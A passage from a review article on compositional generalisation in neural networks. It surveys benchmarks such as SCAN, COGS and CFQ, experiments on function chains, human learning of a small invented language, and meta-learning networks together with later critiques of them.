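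*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) avoided the objection by withholding arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", from training, and reached the same conclusion. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules either.

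### COGS and CFQ

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a larger test in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas:

A cat smiled → cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

The formula means that thing 1 is a cat, event 2 is a smile, and the cat is the one smiling. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counted from zero. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly.

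The training set has 24,155 examples with 21 deliberate gaps, and the test set has 1,000 sentences for each gap. Eighteen gaps are lexical, meaning that the test puts a familiar word in a familiar structure where it never appeared in training. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and an object in the test. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three gaps are structural. In one, phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two require deeper nesting than in training, one of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that…") and one of phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table").

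Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96–99% on ordinary held-out sentences and 16–35% on the gaps. They scored zero or nearly zero on the structural gaps. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. Giving the models 100 examples of each withheld word instead of one helped considerably, but this applies only to the lexical gaps.

A third test, CFQ, measures how new the combinations are by degree, rather than classing them only as familiar or new. Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google generated about 240,000 questions, such as "Was M0 a director and producer of M1", which a network must translate into database queries. The generator records the grammar rules (atoms) and the combinations of rules (compounds) used to produce each question. The designers can then choose training and test sets in which the atoms have similar frequencies but the compounds differ as much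 as possible. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *\*-CFQ*, explain that this makes the test fair because every rule is familiar, but difficult because the rules are combined in unfamiliar ways.

Compound divergence is 0 for a random split and grows as the compounds in the training and test sets become less alike. With about 100,000 training examples, a transformer's accuracy fell from over 98% at a divergence of 0 to under 20% at 0.7. Kim and Linzen object that such a split need not correspond to any principled difference in language, and argue that their own test is stricter because its combinations never occur in training. However, because compound divergence is a scale, it can show how quickly performance declines.

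Tsarkov and colleagues increased the training set to nearly 900,000 examples while keeping model size and the number of training steps fixed. Even then, a divergence of 0.2 produced about ten times as many errors as a divergence of 0. More data of the same kind kept reducing errors at high divergence, though slowly, whereas on random splits the improvement levelled off at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples.

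### What closed much of the gap

Within a few years, ordinary transformers did far better on several of these tests without a graph or a symbolic component. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, mainly changed training settings and how the network represents word positions. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, changed the training data.

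| Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | COGS | 35% | 65% |
| Longer training and other new settings | COGS | 35% | 81% |
| Relative positions and shared layers | SCAN, trained on up to 26 actions and tested on more | 30% | 100% |
| Relative positions and shared layers | CFQ, average of three high-divergence splits | 19% | 20% |
| More verbs and 20 times the data | SCAN, "jump" | 3.5% | 99.7% |
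| More verbs and 20 times the data | SCAN, "around right" | 19.9% | 99.4% |

The first change, training for longer, was almost trivial. Researchers commonly stop training when results on ordinary held-out examples no longer improve. On COGS, these results are nearly perfect early on, while accuracy on new combinations is still rising, so Kim and Linzen stopped training too soon. Their result also depended heavily on the random seed. When Csordás and colleagues changed it from 1 to 2 in the original code, accuracy fell to 2.5%. The later 81% was stable across seeds, but it may be slightly optimistic, because COGS has no separate validation set of new combinations and Csordás and colleagues had to study these effects on the test set.

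The second change was to replace absolute positions with relative ones. A transformer with absolute positions has a separate code for the first word, the second word and so on, and it learns to end its answers where training answers ended. With relative positions, it uses only the distance between two words, and this largely stopped it from ending answers too early. However, accuracy still reached only 20% on Lake and Baroni's original length test, where training answers have up to 22 actions. In that test, 80% of the test commands need compositions that are missing from the training set, so the change seems to have solved the problem of length but not that of recombination.

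In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues raised average accuracy across 12 tasks from 13.7% to 52.7% by using better position codes, adding a mechanism for copying parts of the input, and sharing weights between layers. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, some of their networks added numbers of nine or ten digits with 99% accuracy, compared with 0.5% for the standard design. On the "jump" task, no design scored above 2%.

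These changes are also inductive biases, and relative positions count as a relational one under the broad definition in the 2018 position paper. The networks didn't need explicit graphs to improve, but they still relied on built-in assumptions.

Zhou and colleagues solved "jump" by changing the training data and keeping the same architecture. SCAN has only four verbs of this type, so they added many invented ones, without adding any of the withheld test commands, and kept the total number of training steps the same. Doubling the data raised accuracy to 77%, and multiplying it by 20 brought accuracy close to 100%. Their explanation is that memorising gets harder with every new example, while a rule is no harder to learn when it covers more examples. The network's internal codes support this. On the main axis of variation, "jump" had been at −0.84, far from the other three verbs, which lay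 between 0.02 and 0.75. After training on the larger set, it was at 0.41, close to the others at 0.45 to 0.75. This corrects the fault that Lake and Baroni found in 2017.

Accuracy improved less on real language, rising from 42% to 48% on GeoQuery, a set of questions that people wrote. When Zhou and colleagues arranged the original training data so that the same examples recurred often, accuracy on GeoQuery fell to 25%.

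### What the formulas hid

A high overall score on COGS can hide complete failure on the structural gaps. A network that solves all 18 lexical gaps and none of the three structural ones scores 18/21, or 86%. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists the separate results for earlier systems, and the network with 81% overall scored zero on all three structural gaps.

Wu and colleagues trace much of this failure to the format of the formulas. Variables get their numbers from word positions, so long test sentences contain numbers that never occurred in training, and the network's codes for them are still random. They joined short training examples together and renumbered the variables, which made the examples longer without adding deeper nesting. Networks trained with up to 3,072 of these examples surpassed all published results on deep nesting. This fits Kim and Linzen's observation that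 90% of the errors on deep nesting were answers that ended too early.

The modified subjects were harder. When Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted a few "um"s, to put modifiers in more positions, the transformer's accuracy rose from 0 to 20.5%. They also added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", and accuracy rose to 24.7%, or to 82.7% when the formulas labelled both kinds of modifier the same way. The 82.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the network had already seen modified subjects and only had to accept a different kind of modifier. Wu and colleagues also question whether the original test is fair. Many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner who never sees a modified subject could reasonably conclude that the grammar forbids modified subjects.

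ReCOGS, a revised version of the COGS test, gives variables random numbers and accepts any formula with the right meaning. Recurrent networks correctly interpreted 13.4% of its sentences with modified subjects, and transformers 4.5%. Output format also matters in CFQ. When Ontañón and colleagues had the network write a shorter query, which a program then expanded, accuracy on one high-divergence split rose from about 30% to as much as 55.5%.

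The first failures therefore mixed several problems: recombination, longer answers, unfamiliar labels, too few verbs and training that stopped too soon. They were good evidence that the standard methods of the time did not produce systematic behaviour, but did little to show that the architectures were incapable of it. The failures that remained after the fixes mostly involved combining whole structures, which critics of neural networks had always considered the important case.

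### Chains of functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that success can also mislead, because many "unseen" combinations are not really new. In their tasks, a small transformer reads a string of letters and the names of up to six different functions, and has to write the string that results from applying the functions in sequence. Direct models train only on the final string, while step-by-step models also train on the string after each function.

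Three of the functions show the problem. Filter keeps only the vowels, mode returns the most frequent letter (the alphabetically first if tied), and sort puts letters in alphabetical order.

| Chain | "banana" | "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | aaa → a → a | ee → e → e |
| mode, sort, filter | a → a → a | p → p → nothing |

The two chains agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. Pruthi and colleagues call two chains F and F′ composition equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. Some pairs, such as "sort, then mode" and "mode, then sort", agree on all strings, so a direct model trained on one can answer the other without learning what either function does.

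To remove such coincidences, they also used six random one-to-one mappings of the alphabet, such as one that turns every a into q and every b into f. Different chains of these mappings almost never have the same overall effect, and a check on 1,000 random strings found no duplicates. There are 30 possible chains of two mappings, which were split into 24 for training and six for testing, and 720 possible chains of six. The direct models learned the training chains perfectly and processed new strings with those chains at 90–100% accuracy. On unseen chains, they scored 0% at every chain length from two to six, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect at every length.

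The directly trained transformer scores zero even though its training data contain enough information to work out the missing chains. Suppose that the chain "A, then B" is missing from training, but "A, then D", "C, then D" and "C, then B" are present. Applying "A, then D", undoing "C, then D" and applying "C, then B" has the same effect as "A, then B", because D and C cancel out. A learner that learned separate reusable functions could therefore work out the missing chain, as the learner in the tile example could work out a missing price. Direct training evidently doesn't lead a transformer to learn them. The step-by-step model has an easier task, because its training data show the effect of every function separately and it only has to apply a familiar function to the string it has just written.

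### Accuracy follows shared functions

Direct models seemed to generalise when Pruthi and colleagues added an identity function, which returns its input unchanged and is often useful for making chains the same length. On random splits, the models' accuracy was zero without identity functions and nearly perfect with them. Six mappings and one identity can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 chains, but the position of the identity makes no difference, so the chains form 720 groups of seven with the same effect. In a random 80/20 split, the chance that all six equivalents of a test chain are also in the test set is about 0.2⁶, or one in 16,000, so almost every test chain has an equivalent in the training set.

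The more realistic set of functions consists of sort, filter, mode, shift (which moves each letter one place along the alphabet), and two functions that join strings. Pruthi and colleagues had to measure which chains of these functions were equivalent, so they counted how often each pair of chains gave matching results on 1,000 random inputs. They linked two chains if their results matched at least 1% of the time and treated all chains connected by links as one class. They then varied the share of test chains whose class also occurred in training. In one series of runs, direct models got 0.4% right when no classes were shared, 10% at 50% sharing, 45% at 70%, and 78% at 100%. Gemma 3 1B, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters, showed the same trend after fine-tuning.

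Accuracy stays below 100% even with full sharing, partly because some chains in a class agree on only a few inputs. Some classes also have only four to six members, which leaves too few for training.

The 1% threshold looks extremely low, but the results for other thresholds justify it:

| Two chains count as equivalent above | Accuracy, no shared classes | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
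| 1% matching results | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

With a threshold of 95%, a test chain can match a training chain on 94% of inputs and still count as unrelated. We would therefore expect the high accuracy in the last row from a network that just gives the answer of the most similar training chain. In every row except the first, accuracy without shared classes is below the threshold, as this explanation predicts. The 4% in the first row is slightly higher than predicted, but far too low to suggest that the networks had learned to compose functions.

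Two of the 14 classes that Pruthi and colleagues found among the six-function chains differ mainly in their last two functions. Withholding a whole class from training can therefore also withhold an ending, which makes the test harder for a different reason. The random mappings with identity functions are cleaner evidence because they don't have this weakness, and accuracy there also depended on how many test chains had twins in training.

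### Where each function appears

Coverage, the variety of positions and partners in which the training data show each function, affected both kinds of model. Pruthi and colleagues measure how much it differs between training and test with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one position in the chain, this is

D = Σ p_test × ln(p_test / p_train)

where the sum runs over the functions and each p is the share of chains with that function in that position. Suppose only two functions can come first, and function A does so in 90% of training chains but 10% of test chains. Then D = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76. If the shares are equal in both sets, D is 0. The position measure averages this over all positions, and a second measure applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions. Earlier mathematical work mostly asked whether a function appears in a position at all, whereas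 these measures also register that it appears there rarely.

As the position measure increased, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models. Step-by-step models with absolute positions lost more accuracy than those with relative positions, especially on the random mappings. On those mappings, changes in neighbouring pairs lowered accuracy only slightly unless some pairs were missing from training. They lowered it more on the more realistic functions, which Pruthi and colleagues attribute to shortcuts. Some step-by-step models wrote wrong intermediate strings and still gave the right final answer, which never happened with the random mappings.

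Uneven sampling also reduces variety, because the same few chains recur. At the strongest setting, the number of distinct chains fell from 360 to 50. Pruthi and colleagues therefore compared these models with others trained on equally few chains without the imbalance. The imbalance accounted for nearly all of the loss for the random mappings and had a smaller but still significant effect for the realistic functions.

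Coverage also helps explain why step-by-step models failed on chains much shorter or longer than those in training. The experimenters padded short chains with identity functions, so changing the length also changed which functions appeared at which positions. The variable numbers in COGS caused a similar problem, because testing deeper nesting also meant testing unfamiliar labels.

### Real programs

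Pruthi and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, on a task from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model reads a short program and an input and predicts the output. The benchmark contains several solutions to the same problem, which compute the same function in different ways, sometimes with different libraries.

The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples, which included four of the six solutions to either none, five or all nine of the problems, and tested it on solutions it had not seen. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other solutions to the same problem, but only slightly when it didn't. This held when the function names were replaced with random strings, so the model was not just recognising names. The exceptions were a few problems, including minLength,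 where accuracy improved without any shared solutions, possibly because similar functions appeared under other names.

This makes the effect plausible outside artificial tasks, but the evidence is weaker. The solutions to one problem can differ in length, order and structure, and the researchers didn't control for these differences. They also used just nine problems, chosen only because each had six solutions. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the improvement.

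### Which earlier successes are in doubt

When some functions cancel out, commute or do nothing, a randomly withheld chain can have the same overall effect as a training chain, so a direct model's success on it may not show generalisation. Ramesh and colleagues reported in 2024 that direct models achieved limited but non-zero accuracy on chains of random mappings. Pruthi and colleagues think this accuracy probably came from identity functions used as padding and from averages that included training chains. They propose calling a combination new only if its overall effect differs from that of every training combination.

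SCAN also contains equivalent commands, but they explain little of the success on it. "Walk and jump" and "jump after walk" require the same actions, so in the random 80/20 split about four out of five test commands with a conjunction have an equivalent in the training set. With only 4% of the commands in training, that share falls to about one in 25, and the network still got 93% of the test commands right. The "jump" test withholds all the longer "jump" commands together, so the later success of Zhou and colleagues can't come from such equivalents either.

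SCAN is probably also easier because the answer to "jump twice and walk" shows the contribution of each part side by side. In a chain of functions, each function overwrites the previous result, so a direct model has no access to the intermediate results. More variety was enough to solve the "jump" test, but it may not be enough when those results are hidden.

Whether using an equivalence is a mistake depends on the purpose. It is useful to notice that sorting a string doesn't change its most frequent letter, and a programmer would want a tool to detect this too. The criticism is that a test with many equivalences can't distinguish this ability from the ability to work out a function that nobody has shown the model before.

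The main experiments used transformers with three layers. A 12-layer version and the two pretrained models showed similar trends, but even Llama 3 8B is small compared with the leading models of late 2026. The experiments also used only six functions, and the two-function models saw just 24 combinations, so the zeros don't show what a direct model would do after training on thousands of different functions, the kind of variety that greatly changed the results on SCAN. All the artificial tasks were simple chains, whereas a sentence or a program usually branches, with several results feeding into one later step. Pruthi and colleagues leave open how equivalence and coverage work in branching tasks.

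## People and networks compared on the same task

The 2018 argument for combinatorial generalisation starts from the premise that people are good at it. The classic evidence was mostly thought experiments about ordinary sentences. Someone who has just learned the verb "photobomb" immediately understands "photobomb twice", but they have already heard "twice" with many other verbs. To measure the ability with less help from English, Lake, Linzen and Baroni taught people a small invented language (*Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, 2019).

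### A language of seven words

Each sentence of the language stands for a row of coloured discs. Four words name colours. In the examples here, "dax" means red, "wif" green, "lug" blue and "zup" yellow. The other three words are functions. The participants saw nonsense words for these too, but Goodale and Mascarenhas's English labels are easier to follow.

| Function | What it does | Example | Meaning |
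|---|---|---|---|
| thrice | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax thrice | red red red |
| surround | Puts the first colour on both sides of the second | wif surround dax | green red green |
| after | Swaps what stands on either side of it | dax after lug | blue red |

"Thrice" and "surround" apply to single colour words, while "after" applies to whole phrases, so "wif surround dax after lug" means blue green red green. Lake and Baroni later called these rules the gold grammar.

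Thirty people in the United States took part online. They learned each function from two examples and then answered new instructions. In a final stage, they had to combine the functions. The examples stayed on the screen, so the test didn't depend on memory. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples but occurred in every test instruction, much like "jump" in SCAN. An answer counted as correct only if every disc was right.

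People averaged 84.3% accuracy on the single functions and 76.0% in the final stage. The longest instructions needed six discs and three functions, while the examples had at most four discs and two functions. People got 72.5% of these longest instructions right, so they showed some productivity as well as systematicity. Random guessing would produce the right pair of discs 2.8% of the time, and the right longer rows far less often.

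Lake and colleagues calculated these figures after excluding five people who missed at least two attention checks, as well as the answers from any stage whose examples a participant had failed to learn. The final-stage figure is therefore based on 20 people. With no exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%. The experiment supports a moderate version of the premise, in which most people can work out a function from two examples and combine it with others but make a fair number of mistakes.

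Standard recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never got more than 2.5% of the test instructions right. This comparison favours people, because they had a lifetime of experience with language and the networks had no prior training. A specialised method did much better within the same year, and *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reports that this method beat the human average on one part of the task.

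### The mistakes people make

Many of the mistakes followed a pattern. In 24.4% of them, the participant gave one disc for each word, as if "thrice" were the name of a colour. In 23.3% of the mistakes on instructions with "after", the participant kept the discs in the order of the words instead of swapping them.

To test whether people bring these habits to the task, Lake and colleagues asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen of the 29 gave answers that followed three principles: one disc per word, discs in the order of the words, and a different meaning for each word. Almost everyone gave each instruction its own meaning.

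People also relax these principles when the evidence goes against them. In another experiment, participants learned that "dax" means red and had to say what "zup" means. When red and blue were the only colours available, 18 of 22 people answered with a single blue disc. Participants were less likely to give "zup" a new meaning when the examples already showed different words sharing a meaning, or when six colours were available.

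These habits are inductive biases, and they help people more often than one might expect from the list of mistakes. Expecting each word to contribute its own part lets a learner start recombining words at once, whereas treating each instruction as an indivisible whole would leave no basis for guessing what a new one means. The biases mislead people mainly on function words, because "after" breaks the rule about order and "thrice" breaks the rule about one disc per word. The experiments can't show where the biases come from, since every participant already knew at least one language.

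### Training on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared the same participants with a network that had practised learning languages of this kind. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a standard transformer on a long series of small languages, called episodes. An episode works like this:

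1. A program invents a language. It assigns colours to four words at random and makes up three functions, each with its own pattern for repeating and rearranging its inputs.
2. The program generates 14 examples and 10 new instructions, each with at most eight words and eight discs.
3. It joins one instruction and all the examples into a single string, such as "zup thrice | dax → red | zup → yellow | dax thrice → red red red".
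4. The transformer reads this string and writes an answer. Training shifts its weights towards the correct one, which here is yellow yellow yellow.
5. In the next episode, "zup" may mean blue, or it may be a function.

The meaning of "zup" keeps changing, so the network can't memorise it and has to work it out from the examples each time. It also has to repeat the answers to the examples, which turned out to be important for successful training. The transformer had about 1.4 million weights and went through 100,000 languages 50 times, for a total of about 120 million questions. Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and tested the network on the gold grammar, which they had kept out of training.

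For 20% of the training questions given to the main version of the network, the program replaced the correct answer with a typical human error, such as one disc per word or a function with its inputs swapped. A second version, called algebraic, was trained without these errors.

### How the network compared with people

The best network from ten training runs got every test instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer. Lake and Baroni report in the supplement to their paper that the average across the ten runs was 92.9%. They also had the best network draw answers at random according to its own probabilities, so that they could compare its errors with people's.

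| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One disc per word, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Word order kept, as a share of errors with "after" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The close match in the first row is weak evidence that the network behaves like people, because the designers chose the 20% error rate to match human accuracy. The correlation of 0.79 across the ten instructions is more informative, because it shows that the network tended to do worse on the same instructions as people did.

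Lake and Baroni also measured how well different models predict people's answers, using the log-likelihood. This is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to the answers people chose. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Learning from examples | Guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gold grammar with random slips | −538.8 | |
| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
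| Network trained only on correct answers | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| Network trained on human-like answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |

On the first task, Lake and Baroni treat differences of less than 8 as ties, so the network only equals a symbolic model that is given the gold grammar and makes the usual human mistakes. The network does much better on the second task, but there it had trained on other participants' answers, while the symbolic model had only the three fixed biases. This shows that a network can learn regularities the modeller didn't think of, which is useful in psychology, but it doesn't show that people's minds work without symbols.

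The network was less flexible than people in assigning a new meaning to each new word. When Lake and Baroni repeated the "dax" and "zup" experiment, 68.2% of people's answers gave the new word a new meaning, against 98.0% for a network trained on both earlier tasks. Evidence that led people to change their answers had no effect on that network's. Another network, trained on the answers from this experiment, gave the new word a new meaning 68.6% of the time and reproduced the pattern in people's answers, which suggests that the network needs training on each kind of generalisation.

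They also tested GPT-4, then a new language model, on the gold grammar. It got 58% right when the examples ran from shortest to longest and all the questions came together. Its score fell to 39% when each question came separately, and to 14% when all the questions came together but in random order. These figures date from 2023 and are weak evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026.

### Results on SCAN and COGS

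For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni created the episodes by shuffling the meanings of words in the training data, so that "jump" might mean "run" in one episode and "look" in the next. The table gives error rates for the same transformer design with and without training on these episodes.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
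| SCAN, "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical gaps | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The improvement on SCAN is large. On the lexical gaps in COGS, ordinary training had already reached 94%, leaving much less room for improvement. The network still got everything wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three structural gaps in COGS, because shuffling words only gives it practice with new words in familiar sentence structures.

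The network had no added relational structure in these tests, but its training data contained some of the designers' knowledge. For COGS, the designers decided which words could exchange meanings, and kept 406 common nouns, 103 names and two groups of verbs separate. Training a network on rotated molecules similarly builds in assumptions about symmetry through the examples instead of the architecture.

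Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their method works when a new language resembles the training languages as a whole, even if the individual sentences are new. But they noted that a standard network trained this way will not automatically handle a different kind of language.

### A hundred new sentences

The gold grammar allows many more sentences than the ten in the human experiment. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 others at random and gave them to the algebraic network along with the original examples. They tested each sentence under every assignment of words to meanings. The assignment should make no difference, because the words are arbitrary. The network got 51 sentences right under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

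One failure was very close to a success. The original test included the pattern "zup surround zup after zup thrice", which the network answered correctly. Replacing the first "zup" with "dax" gives

dax surround zup after zup thrice → yellow yellow yellow red yellow red

With this small change, the network was right in 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46%. Accuracy depended on the colour assigned to the word that appeared only by itself in the examples. It was 62% for green but 16% for yellow. Understanding the first sentence but not the second would be the kind of gap that, according to Fodor and Pylyshyn, no speaker has.

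Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that the fixed order of the examples might be causing the errors. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy on this sentence from 46% to 64%, or from 70% to 86% if answers that fit another way of bracketing the sentence also count as correct. Order accounts for part of the failure, at least on this pattern. With yellow, accuracy was still only 41%. Goodale and Mascarenhas regard the effect of order as a further lack of systematicity, since the same facts in a different order should lead to the same answer.

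People can be sensitive to order as well. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a task with combinations of colours and animals, which people learn better when related trials come in blocks than when they alternate. A network trained by meta-learning showed the same advantage and could also handle combinations missing from its examples. A learner that is sensitive to order may therefore still recombine as people do. In the disc experiment, however, people had every example in view and could reread them.

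### Repeating once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas next replaced "thrice" with functions that repeat a colour some other number of times. Every function in the training languages had produced between two and eight items, and the network failed outside this range. It couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times or to "repeat" it once, which means leaving it as it is. It even failed to copy answers that appeared in the examples.

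The failure at nine may occur because the network stops at the length of the longest answer in training, which is eight discs. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* that similar networks almost always stop there, even when the first eight discs are correct and more should follow. This limit could also partly explain why accuracy declined as the number of repetitions rose from two to eight. Goodale and Mascarenhas measured the decline on the original test sentences, some of which combine the repetition with other functions. A sentence with six repetitions and a "surround" needs an answer of nine discs, which is too long for the network whatever it has learned about repeating. When Willkomm and colleagues tested single functions on single colours, accuracy stayed above 93% from two to eight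 repetitions.

Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks on languages in which no function had a pattern of length four. These networks couldn't reliably repeat a colour four times, even though their training included both shorter and longer patterns. A limit on length can't explain this failure or the one at length one. Someone who had grasped the idea of repeating a colour n times would find four as easy as three or five.

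The network handles new patterns well when their length is familiar from training, but does poorly on lengths it has not seen. This is compatible with the accuracy of over 99% that Lake and Baroni had reported on 26 functions absent from training, because all 26 had patterns of length eight and the network had trained on many other patterns of that length. The test also used only single colour words, so the network could copy the pattern from an example and replace the colours.

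### Old rules in new languages

In their 2025 critique, Woydt and colleagues examined how new the 200 languages in the standard test were by comparing only their functions, ignoring the names of words and colours. In 179 of the 200 languages, the same combination of functions had already occurred in training. A high score on this test can therefore come from recognising a familiar set of functions and working out which word stands for which function.

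They also found languages that the network handled badly, including one where it got 41% of the answers right, its worst result. This language has one word for doubling and another for tripling. The doubling word appears in only one example, where a colour followed by the tripling word and then the doubling word gives six discs. Since tripling gives three discs, the other word must double them. The network instead treated both words as tripling.

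The critique appears to have used the version of the network trained to make human errors, so some of the network's mistakes could have been imitations of those errors. But Willkomm and colleagues tested all three networks that Lake and Baroni had released, including the algebraic one, and two of their own on the same language. All five scored between 37% and 42%, so training on human errors is not the main reason for the mistakes. Nobody has reported how people do on this language, and they may also find it hard to work out a function from a single example that also contains another function.

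### Both parts right and the whole wrong

The tests with one or nine repetitions go beyond the training languages, and Lake and Baroni expected the method to fail there. Its errors within the trained range are more serious evidence against it. When Willkomm and colleagues retrained the transformer, it averaged 95.2% on the standard test, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word instructions to 64.5% on eight-word instructions, all within the lengths it had practised. Most instructions in the training set are short, and 76.5% of its questions use at most one function.

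Their most revealing experiment uses two functions. One of them, f, swaps its two inputs, and the other, g, keeps them in order. If a, b, c and d are colour words and f splits the sentence before g does, the right reading is

a f b g c f d → d b c a

The examples included both functions and both ways of mixing them in shorter sentences. The network could reproduce every example, but it got none of the sentences of this form right. In about 80% of cases it answered d c b a, which is the answer for "a f b f c f d", as if the middle function also swapped its inputs.

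The researchers then tested the inner and outer steps separately. They asked the network for the inner part of the sentence by itself and, in a separate question, replaced that part with plain colour words that give its correct result, so only the outer step remained. The network got both questions right in 98.8% of cases. When the functions came in the order g, f, g and g split the sentence first, it got both parts right every time but the whole sentence right only 2.6% of the time. The algebraic network that Lake and Baroni released showed the same pattern.

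This is the clearest evidence that the network recombines without composing in the full sense. It fails to use the result of one step as the input to the next within a single answer, even though it can carry out each step, both functions are of a familiar kind, and the sentence isn't too long. The direct models that Pruthi and colleagues trained on chains of functions had the same difficulty.

Willkomm and colleagues also found that the network handled new combinations of familiar function types and patterns much better than new types of function. When they paired a familiar type with long patterns that had only occurred with other types in training, accuracy was 95%, about the same as for familiar pairings. When they changed the type, for instance by giving a function three inputs or having it ignore one, accuracy was between 13% and 45%.

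In another test, Willkomm and colleagues gave the network examples implying that "dax" means blue yellow, although every colour word in the training languages stands for exactly one disc. The network reproduced all the examples correctly but gave a single disc when asked for "dax" alone. People also prefer one disc per word, but many drop this preference when the examples contradict it.

### What people would do

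None of the critics tested people on their new sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not behave like the network, and argue that anyone who claims a model is human-like should provide the evidence. They are very probably right about repeating a colour four times. How people would do on seven-word sentences with three functions is less clear, since participants in the original experiment got about a quarter of the final-stage instructions wrong.

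Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that the network generalises as people do remains open beyond the ten original instructions, although the network's rigid treatment of new words already counts against it. Whether the network applies the rules of a language consistently is a separate question. The critics have shown that it doesn't, and human results can't change that. Willkomm and colleagues accept this distinction and say that their results don't test whether the network makes errors where people do.

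### Learning to recombine through practice

Lake and Baroni don't appear to have published a reply to these tests. The nearest thing to a general defence is Irie and Lake's (2024) *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, which doesn't discuss the critics' results. They argue that networks do poorly on tests of recombination because ordinary training gives them no reason to recombine known parts and few chances to practise. Meta-learning trains this ability directly. On this view, combinatorial generalisation should be an explicit goal of training, but designers don't have to build it into the architecture.

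The same method has worked outside language. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to puzzles in which an object on a grid moves, turns, grows or changes colour. The object's shape might signal that it turns, its colour that it moves right, and a certain neighbour that it grows. The examples show these signals singly and in pairs, and the question combines all three. A transformer with 5.7 million weights solved 78% of the test puzzles, whose combinations of changes had not occurred in training. Accuracy averaged 87% over four ways of splitting the data.

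GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, general language models that are now well out of date, each solved less than 3% of the puzzles. They had no special practice, whereas the small network trained on about 83,000 puzzles of this exact type. A larger language model that first trained on similar puzzles scored below 1%, but it reached 78% after further training on the examples in the test puzzles. The comparison is better evidence of the value of relevant practice than of the limits of language models.

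When Mondorf and colleagues removed the examples with two signals, average accuracy fell from 87% to 21%, with large differences between the four splits. Removing the examples with one signal lowered it only to 75%. The network could extend a combination of two changes to three but was much worse at building the combination from its separate parts. This fits the results on discs, where success also depended on having seen similar combinations.

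Irie and Lake suggest that children may also acquire the skill through practice. A child often hears a new word and soon has to understand it in a new phrase, much like a small episode with examples and a query. They point out that children get better at learning words as they grow older, and that preschool children seem to work out the combined effect of two visual changes while infants don't. Maturation could explain both findings equally well. The age at which this ability appears is also in doubt. In 2025, Isabelle Dautriche and Emmanuel Chemla reported evidence of compositional abilities in one-year-olds, which would leave much less time for practice.

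Lake and Baroni acknowledge that the training in their 2023 experiment does not model childhood. No child works through 100,000 artificial languages with the correct answers supplied. Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning model trained on the kind and amount of experience a child has. Training one would be the most direct test of their hypothesis, because success would show that ordinary experience contains enough practice.

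An easier test could use the existing task. Willkomm and colleagues propose training on a wider range of languages, with more deeply combined functions, and then checking whether the failure on "f, g, f" disappears or moves to longer sentences. They expect that training on one more combination would only add it to the familiar ones. Zhou and colleagues did solve SCAN's "jump" test with more varied training, but the disc sentences also depend on intermediate results that the network never outputs.

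## Mathematical results and scaling experiments

A plain transformer solved SCAN's "jump" test when it was trained on more varied data. Tasks whose structure the experimenter knows exactly make it easier to study how much variety a network needs, and what kind.

### Families of tasks

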